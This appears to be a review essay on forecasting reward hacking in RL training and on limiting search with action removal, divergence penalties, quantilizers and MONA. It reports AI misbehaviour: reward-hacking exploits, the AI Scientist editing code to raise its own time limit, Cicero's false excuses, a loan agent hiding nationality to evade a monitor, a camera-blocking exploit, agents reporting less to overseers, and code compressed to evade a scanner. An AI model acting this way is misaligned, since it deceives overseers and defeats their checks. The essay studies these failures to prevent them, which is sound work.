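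Overseers can now estimate whether training will reinforce a behaviour, if they can name it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in a puzzle world where they knew exactly what the model had learned before.

In a typical puzzle, an agent faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. The key normally works 80% of the time. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt looks the same either way. After two failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

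0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.57

If the agent has one try left, the hammer is the better choice whenever this probability is above 0.44. The researchers trained small language models on 9 million games played by a scripted player and controlled how often that player switched to the hammer in time. They then applied reinforcement learning.

The models learned to switch at the right moment when timely switches were common in the games. When such switches were rare, the model in nearly every run learned to switch on either all nine test puzzles or none. In 138 of 210 runs it learned to switch on none of them, in 53 on all nine, and in 19 on some.

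The number of successful groups explained the difference. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem in groups, so a group can teach the model to use the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. If an attempt at problem *i* does this with probability *q*ᵢ, and each group has *N* attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

Σ [1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)ᴺ]

where Σ adds up the terms for all the groups in the run. Researchers can calculate this from the base model before training. About half the runs learned the new action when the expected number was 35. The share was about one in ten at 10 groups and nine in ten at 80.

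This explains why large groups can be worse for discovery. Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, 5% of problems have a changed lock, and each attempt at one of those has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of a winning switch. With groups of 4, the run includes 1,280 groups with a changed lock, and about 99 of them should contain a success. With groups of 256, it includes only 20 such groups, and nearly all of them should contain a success. The expected number of winning attempts is the same, but with groups of 256 most of them occur in groups that already have a winner. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

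An action that training seems unable to discover may only need a longer run. Where no run had learned a rare switch, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried four and eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned it. Their count of successful groups predicted 15.1. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they fitted the curve relating the count to success using all 400 of their main runs. In a further 910 runs with different settings, the count still predicted success better than the number of attempts or distinct problems did. But some settings needed two or three times as many successful groups, so the figure of 35 does not carry over to other systems.

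An overseer could use this method in reverse, to estimate whether a planned run is long enough for the agent to learn a known exploit. One serious obstacle is that the method was tested only in a toy world, on models with at most 85 million parameters. A more fundamental one is that someone has to name the action before they can calculate its chance of success. Nobody could have done this for the yellow mold because, unlike the hammer, it wasn't known beforehand.

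Even a named action can spread further than overseers would expect from the count. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine test puzzles during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer on that puzzle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit from the other puzzles. An exploit that is rewarded on a few tasks could presumably spread to others in the same way.

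### How well forecasts of exploits have done

Several groups have tested forecasts of exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with another model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers tried to predict which of 14 known types of worthless answer the trained model would exploit first.

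They calculated each type's "exposure", the number of rewarded answers of that type to expect in each training step:

exposure = number of answers × share of answers of that type × share the judge accepts

Suppose a model generates 256 answers per step. If it gives one worthless answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts that answer in 61% of cases, the answer's exposure, or the expected number of times it is accepted per step, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1. If the model gives a second worthless answer only 0.5% of the time, that answer's exposure is about 1.2, even if the judge accepts it in 90% of cases. An audit of the judge alone would identify the second answer as the bigger problem because of its higher acceptance rate, even though the first has greater exposure.

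A type of worthless answer took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the type with the highest exposure. The type the judge accepted most often was first in only 6 of those runs, and the type the model produced most often was first in 2. The researchers then recorded predictions for ten further runs. When they blocked one type of answer, they predicted the first exploit correctly in 3 of 4 runs. When they made only two types likely, they predicted it correctly in all 6 runs, including roughly when it would happen.

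These forecasts covered only the first exploit. By the end of three of those last six runs, the other type of answer, which the judge accepted more often, had replaced the first. The researchers also had to plant the worthless answers in the model's earlier training, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 types.

No exploit took hold on easy problems, even at exposure levels that let exploits take hold on hard ones. On hard problems, a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

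In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted the training step at which models would first use a known loophole in at least half of their attempts. They trained the models to write code in environments with one of two loopholes. A model's initial rate of cheating was not enough to predict the timing. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that step, because the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also mattered.

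Their simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, cheating and other answers for each problem, and estimates from real runs how each success changes them. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset in eight new training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, presumably because onset varies too much between runs for five to give a reliable estimate.

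The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real runs, these delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset.

Deng and colleagues also found that more attempts per problem could make the onset earlier, whereas larger groups hindered discovery in the puzzle world. These results need not conflict, because the puzzle experiment held the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups meant fewer problems. Adding attempts without cutting the number of problems gives a rare exploit more chances to appear.

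Both forecasts need an estimate of how often a model cheats at the start, which is hard to get when the exploit is very rare. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried to estimate such rates by giving a model the opening words of a line of reasoning that leads to an exploit, and correcting for how unlikely the model was to begin that way. At the first checkpoint, this method gave a rate of about 3 in a billion, whereas direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000.

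In 62.5% of the 56 exploits found at another early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no exploit-related words. These exploits looked like accidents, and signs of intent became common only later. An overseer who monitors a model's reasoning for plans to cheat could therefore miss the period when the exploits begin.

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated six cases where a type of exploit later became common from ten where it did not. EleutherAI warns that the task was too easy because it mostly required telling a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The model also learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning.

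| What the researchers predicted | Result |
|---|---|
| First exploit, main runs (Lyu and colleagues) | 12 of 12 |
| First exploit with one type blocked (Lyu and colleagues) | 3 of 4 |
| First exploit with two types made likely (Lyu and colleagues) | 6 of 6 |
| Whether any exploit would take hold with a new judge (Lyu and colleagues) | 8 of 9 |
| When a known exploit would take over (Deng and colleagues) | 11.3% average error |
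| Which exploits would become common (EleutherAI) | All 16 cases separated, on an easy task |

These hit rates are high, but every forecast was about exploits already on a list, and none of the experiments measured how often someone can name an exploit that isn't listed yet. Searching for exploits can lengthen the list. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), AI agents tried to cheat on 1,968 computer-terminal tasks and found 323 of them (about 16%) exploitable. The other 84% may not be safe, since the *NetHack* environment also seemed sound until a stronger agent showed otherwise.

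There is much less data on forecasts by people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Owain Evans recalled a small survey about emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Evans's team asked people to predict the result without telling them what it was, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans did not know of any theory that had predicted it either.

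Side effects like this are hard to anticipate because they lie outside the task overseers are scoring. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes another example, in which language model agents learned to work in teams for a shared reward. The agents still refused nearly all harmful requests, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to a human overseer. The researchers suspect this happened because nothing in the training rewarded reporting.

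## Limiting search to what overseers can foresee

Forecasts cover only the exploits that someone has thought to list. Overseers can also limit the agent itself, so that it is unlikely to find anything they could not have foreseen. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual remedy of noticing bad behaviour and then changing the reward. That remedy works only if someone can tell the behaviour is bad.

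### Removing actions

The simplest limit is to remove some of the agent's possible actions, as the tokamak team did with the coils. Designers can keep an agent that manages a data centre within a safe range of settings, or stop an agent that uses a computer from permanently deleting files. The agent can still optimize freely with the actions that remain.

This works for hazards that people already know about. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there are usually many ways to do something in the real world, so banning one leaves the others open. The AI Scientist, the automated research system that proposed the grokking study, ran its experiments under a two-hour time limit. Dharna and colleagues report that when one experiment took too long, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. Its designers had let it edit the code that set the limit.

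A rule can also fail to cover an option that nobody considered. Cicero, an agent from Meta, played the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in writing. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. The expert player Markus Zijlstra noticed that when Cicero was about to betray an ally, it often sent no message at all, because a filter rejected every honest message as bad strategy. Afterwards it often apologised and wrote that it had not seen the ally's message in time. The rule applied to what Cicero said about its plans, so it did not prevent the silence or the false excuse.

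### Staying close to human behaviour

Designers can penalize an agent for behaving differently from people instead of listing forbidden actions. This might help prevent accidents like one at OpenAI, where researchers trained a language model too hard on a reward for positive-sounding text and it learned to steer every story they tried towards a wedding party.

A divergence penalty discourages this kind of drift. The agent maximizes

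expected reward − λ × *D*(π ‖ τ)

where π is the agent's policy, τ is a model of what people do, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler, is

*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) × log [π(*a*) / τ(*a*)]

with the sum taken over all actions *a*. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows when the agent often does things that people rarely do. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes this objective:

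π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*R*(*a*)/λ)

where *R*(*a*) is the reward for action *a*. The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

Suppose people choose a risky move 0.1% of the time and a safe move otherwise, and the risky move earns 0.001 more reward on average. With λ = 0.01, the penalty outweighs the extra reward, and the agent plays the risky move 0.11% of the time. With λ = 0.0001, it plays the risky move 96% of the time.

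These two values of λ come from Diplodocus, an agent that plays Diplomacy without messages. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the penalty to make the agent play well with people. Diplomacy players need one another's help, and an agent that has only played against itself may not cooperate the way people do. In a 200-game tournament with one agent and six people per game, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, while DORA, an agent trained without human data, averaged 13%. Seven equally good players would average 14% each. Staying close to human play seems to have improved the results here.

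The penalty did not make the agent cautious. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. But one said the version trained with the weaker penalty sometimes played too aggressively for a tournament, and called the version with the stronger penalty "practical" and "boring". Another thought the weaker-penalty version neglected its own position for "questionable adventures".

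Zijlstra remembers a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position. Dharna and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning maximizes the average result, while people give more weight to the worst case. A strategy that earns 60% of the points half the time and nothing otherwise averages 30%, so reinforcement learning favors it over one that always earns 25%.

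However, Diplodocus is a weak test of what a strong penalty would do. Bakhtin and colleagues used a range of λ values to model the players' behavior, but after the first turn the agent chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. The human model therefore helped the agent predict other players much more than it restrained the agent's own play.

A stronger penalty would still measure the wrong thing because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, the divergence is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. A harmless but unusual opening can receive a larger penalty than a common but reckless one.

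### Why the penalty weakens in new situations

The penalty also depends on a model of people, which has to extrapolate to situations outside its training data. Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, but the model assigns a 1% chance to pressing it because there is too little data to rule that out. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the operator.

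Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a more general result for an idealized model of people. This model considers every computer program that might describe how people behave. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and programs that predict badly lose weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program in the model and write a second version that behaves identically until some new kind of event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward.
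2. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the second version starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
3. Until the event happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data about people can change that ratio.
4. After the event, the agent can follow the reward-maximizing plan at a total cost of about Δ bits of divergence.

If the change takes 50 bits (an invented figure), the agent incurs about 50 bits once, however long it goes on maximizing reward. Over 10,000 actions, that averages 0.005 bits per action. More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

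Real language models are not ideal predictors, and Cohen and colleagues say that 2024 systems were too weak to show exactly this failure. But when they trained a language model with the penalty, it exploited the fact that the base model does not readily rule out simple behaviour. They write that the result is "not catastrophic, but it is bad".

One proposal is to replace the base model with a model that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This would make the agent more cautious in new situations, where the ordinary penalty is weakest. Nobody can compute the proposed model exactly, so its proponents could not test it.

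### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a limit on how much more often than people an agent can take any single action. A quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, picks at random from the best-scoring part of a distribution of human-like actions. It works as follows:

1. Give each action *a* a base probability γ(*a*), such as how likely a person would be to take it.
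2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With *q* = 1 the agent imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it comes to choose the best-scoring action that people might take.

The kept actions have a total base probability of *q*, so the last step divides each of their probabilities by *q*. All other actions get zero. The quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) therefore satisfies

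*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

for every action. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. On average, the quantilizer therefore does at most 1/*q* times as much harm as the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

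If *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses a move that people make once in 10,000 times at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of the time, however well the move scores. Expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. If a human trader's actions on the stock market cause an average of $2 of damage each, the quantilizer's actions cause an average of at most $200 each, even if its score ignores damage. The same limit applies to good moves, so a quantilizer with this setting, based on AlphaGo's model of human play, would have played Move 37 at most 1% of the time.

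Limiting each action's probability separately makes this guarantee stronger than a limit on total divergence. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, from its base distribution. An agent limited only to that total divergence could take the one-in-10,000 action half the time, which uses only 5.6 bits.

A common shortcut is to sample 100 human-like answers and use the one that scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is in the sample, so the same bound applies, and its probability of being chosen is at most 100 times its base probability. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes this selection more pessimistic to reduce reward hacking, though its proofs cover only a simplified setting.

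*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied a similar method for agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. The agent picks at random among states with a high observed reward. This may sacrifice a lot of observed reward, but it often increases true reward. If 5 of 100 high-scoring states have a false reward, a random choice picks one of them 5% of the time, whereas an agent that always picks the highest score might pick one every time.

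If one in 1,000 human-like actions is catastrophic, the bound allows a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 to choose a catastrophe every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how to choose the level of risk. It adds that lowering *q* can seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent makes each decision separately. With *q* = 0.01, a particular sequence of two actions can become 100² = 10,000 times as likely as it is for people, and a sequence of three can become a million times as likely. Applying the method to whole plans restores the hundredfold bound, but the designer then needs a realistic distribution of human plans.

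### Approving one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead limits how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow, so it can reinforce an early step that sets up an exploit later. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, provided the overseer can see the point of each step.

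Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which must pass them. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.8 for quality, and the program then earns 0.5. Easy tests earn 0.7, and the program then earns 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 1.3 and 1.7, so it favours easy tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, 0.8 and 0.7, so it favours thorough tests, even if the overseer does not know why an agent might benefit from easy ones.

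Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement through training.

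In a second experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only its rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers changed the nationality in the application.

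The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid on which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. The attempt ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push in both and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original team's released data to report the final rates for agents controlled by neural networks, and adds a test in which a trained model gives the approval.

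| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best trained approval model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns match the published result, but they are not new evidence because Heath took them from the original data. In the last column, the agent avoided the exploit mostly by failing at the task. Heath attributes this to too little training, since that run had 1,536 steps and the original had about a million. The approval model also learned to predict which behaviour was hacking, so building it required labelled examples of the exploit. The original MONA needs no such examples, which is its main advantage.

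An overseer's approval of a step must not depend on the step's results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the agent went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in its wording. A safer overseer predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what happens next. Overseers could consult a research team or a prediction market to recognize more good plans, but the researchers or traders might approve a step because they foresee that an exploit will score well.

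MONA does not prevent single-step exploits. In the programming experiment, the agent could still have written a program that simply stored the expected answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small that is for a very capable agent. They also show that an agent trained with MONA can still find a multi-step exploit by accident, although training gives it no reason to look for one.

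MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and overseers could still detect most exploits. They expected this to change as agents became more capable.

### What the limits would exclude

All four methods discard some good plans along with the bad ones.

| Limit | Good plans it still allows | Good plans it excludes |
|---|---|---|
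| Removing actions | Any use of the remaining actions | Any plan that needs a removed action |
| Divergence penalty | Rare human actions with a large enough advantage | Actions to which the human model gives almost no chance |
| Quantilizer | A varied choice of high-scoring human-like actions | Regular use of one very rare action |
| MONA | Plans whose steps each look useful to the overseer | Plans whose early steps look pointless or wrong |

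Critics can argue that the plans these limits exclude are the main reason to use search. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to find Move 37, because even experts did not see its point. Still, if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, an agent trained with MONA does at least as well as the expert and can do better. But it improves on the expert one step at a time, whereas AlphaGo could learn from the results of whole games.

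Dharna and colleagues want to direct surprise, not eliminate it. They draw on Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's argument that the steps towards a major discovery rarely look like progress beforehand. If so, an overseer who approves one step at a time will reject many of the steps that matter. The maze experiments support this argument on a small scale, because a search for new behaviour reached the exit far more often than a search for progress towards it. However, the discoveries that Dharna and colleagues celebrate come mostly from games, mathematics and simulation, where a failed attempt did little harm.

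The case for limiting search is that overseers often cannot tell a discovery from an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues argue that AlphaGo's Move 37 was good because Go defines winning exactly. When the reward might be wrong, a high score does not guarantee that a strategy is good.

Sheth and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about open-ended systems, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal. They define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks even when the results are new, so running a high-stakes system without that ability is a risk. They also argue that no open-ended system can be fast, novel and safe at once. They would accept a slower search with less novelty for drug discovery, more risk for games and art, and no novelty for self-driving cars. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but they do not prove it. A search for mathematical proofs can largely avoid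 the trade-off by using a proof checker.

The disagreement depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose 90% of the unexplained strategies that score well are good, and each good one gains 1 unit. Acting on them produces a net gain on average only if a bad one loses less than 9 units. A bad strategy in Go loses one game, but one on a tokamak could ruin the machine. For a new kind of strategy, overseers also usually don't know what percentage are good.

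Unrestricted search therefore makes most sense for mathematics, games and designs that people can test before using. Limits make more sense when an agent acts in the world, its goal is vague and its mistakes are hard to reverse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money using a computer, which discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, but further training against the scanner teaches the agent to evade it by compressing the code. MONA gives the agent no incentive to compress the code unless doing so looks useful to the overseer.

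In many tasks, people can leave the search unrestricted and limit only which results they put into use. Krenn's program could try any arrangement of optical parts because it produced designs in a simulator, and physicists studied the results before anyone relied on them. This approach keeps more discoveries than limiting the search, but overseers must be able to evaluate the results. It does not work for agents that have to learn on live systems or that act too quickly for anyone to review their plans.

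Letting an agent search freely in a safe setting can also reduce how much later limits hold agents back. Zijlstra now uses a scaled-down version of Diplodocus's strategy, retreating to safer regions when attacked instead of always defending the home territory. As more players adopt such strategies, a model of human play will assign the strategies higher probabilities, and an agent that must stay close to human play will be able to use them more often.
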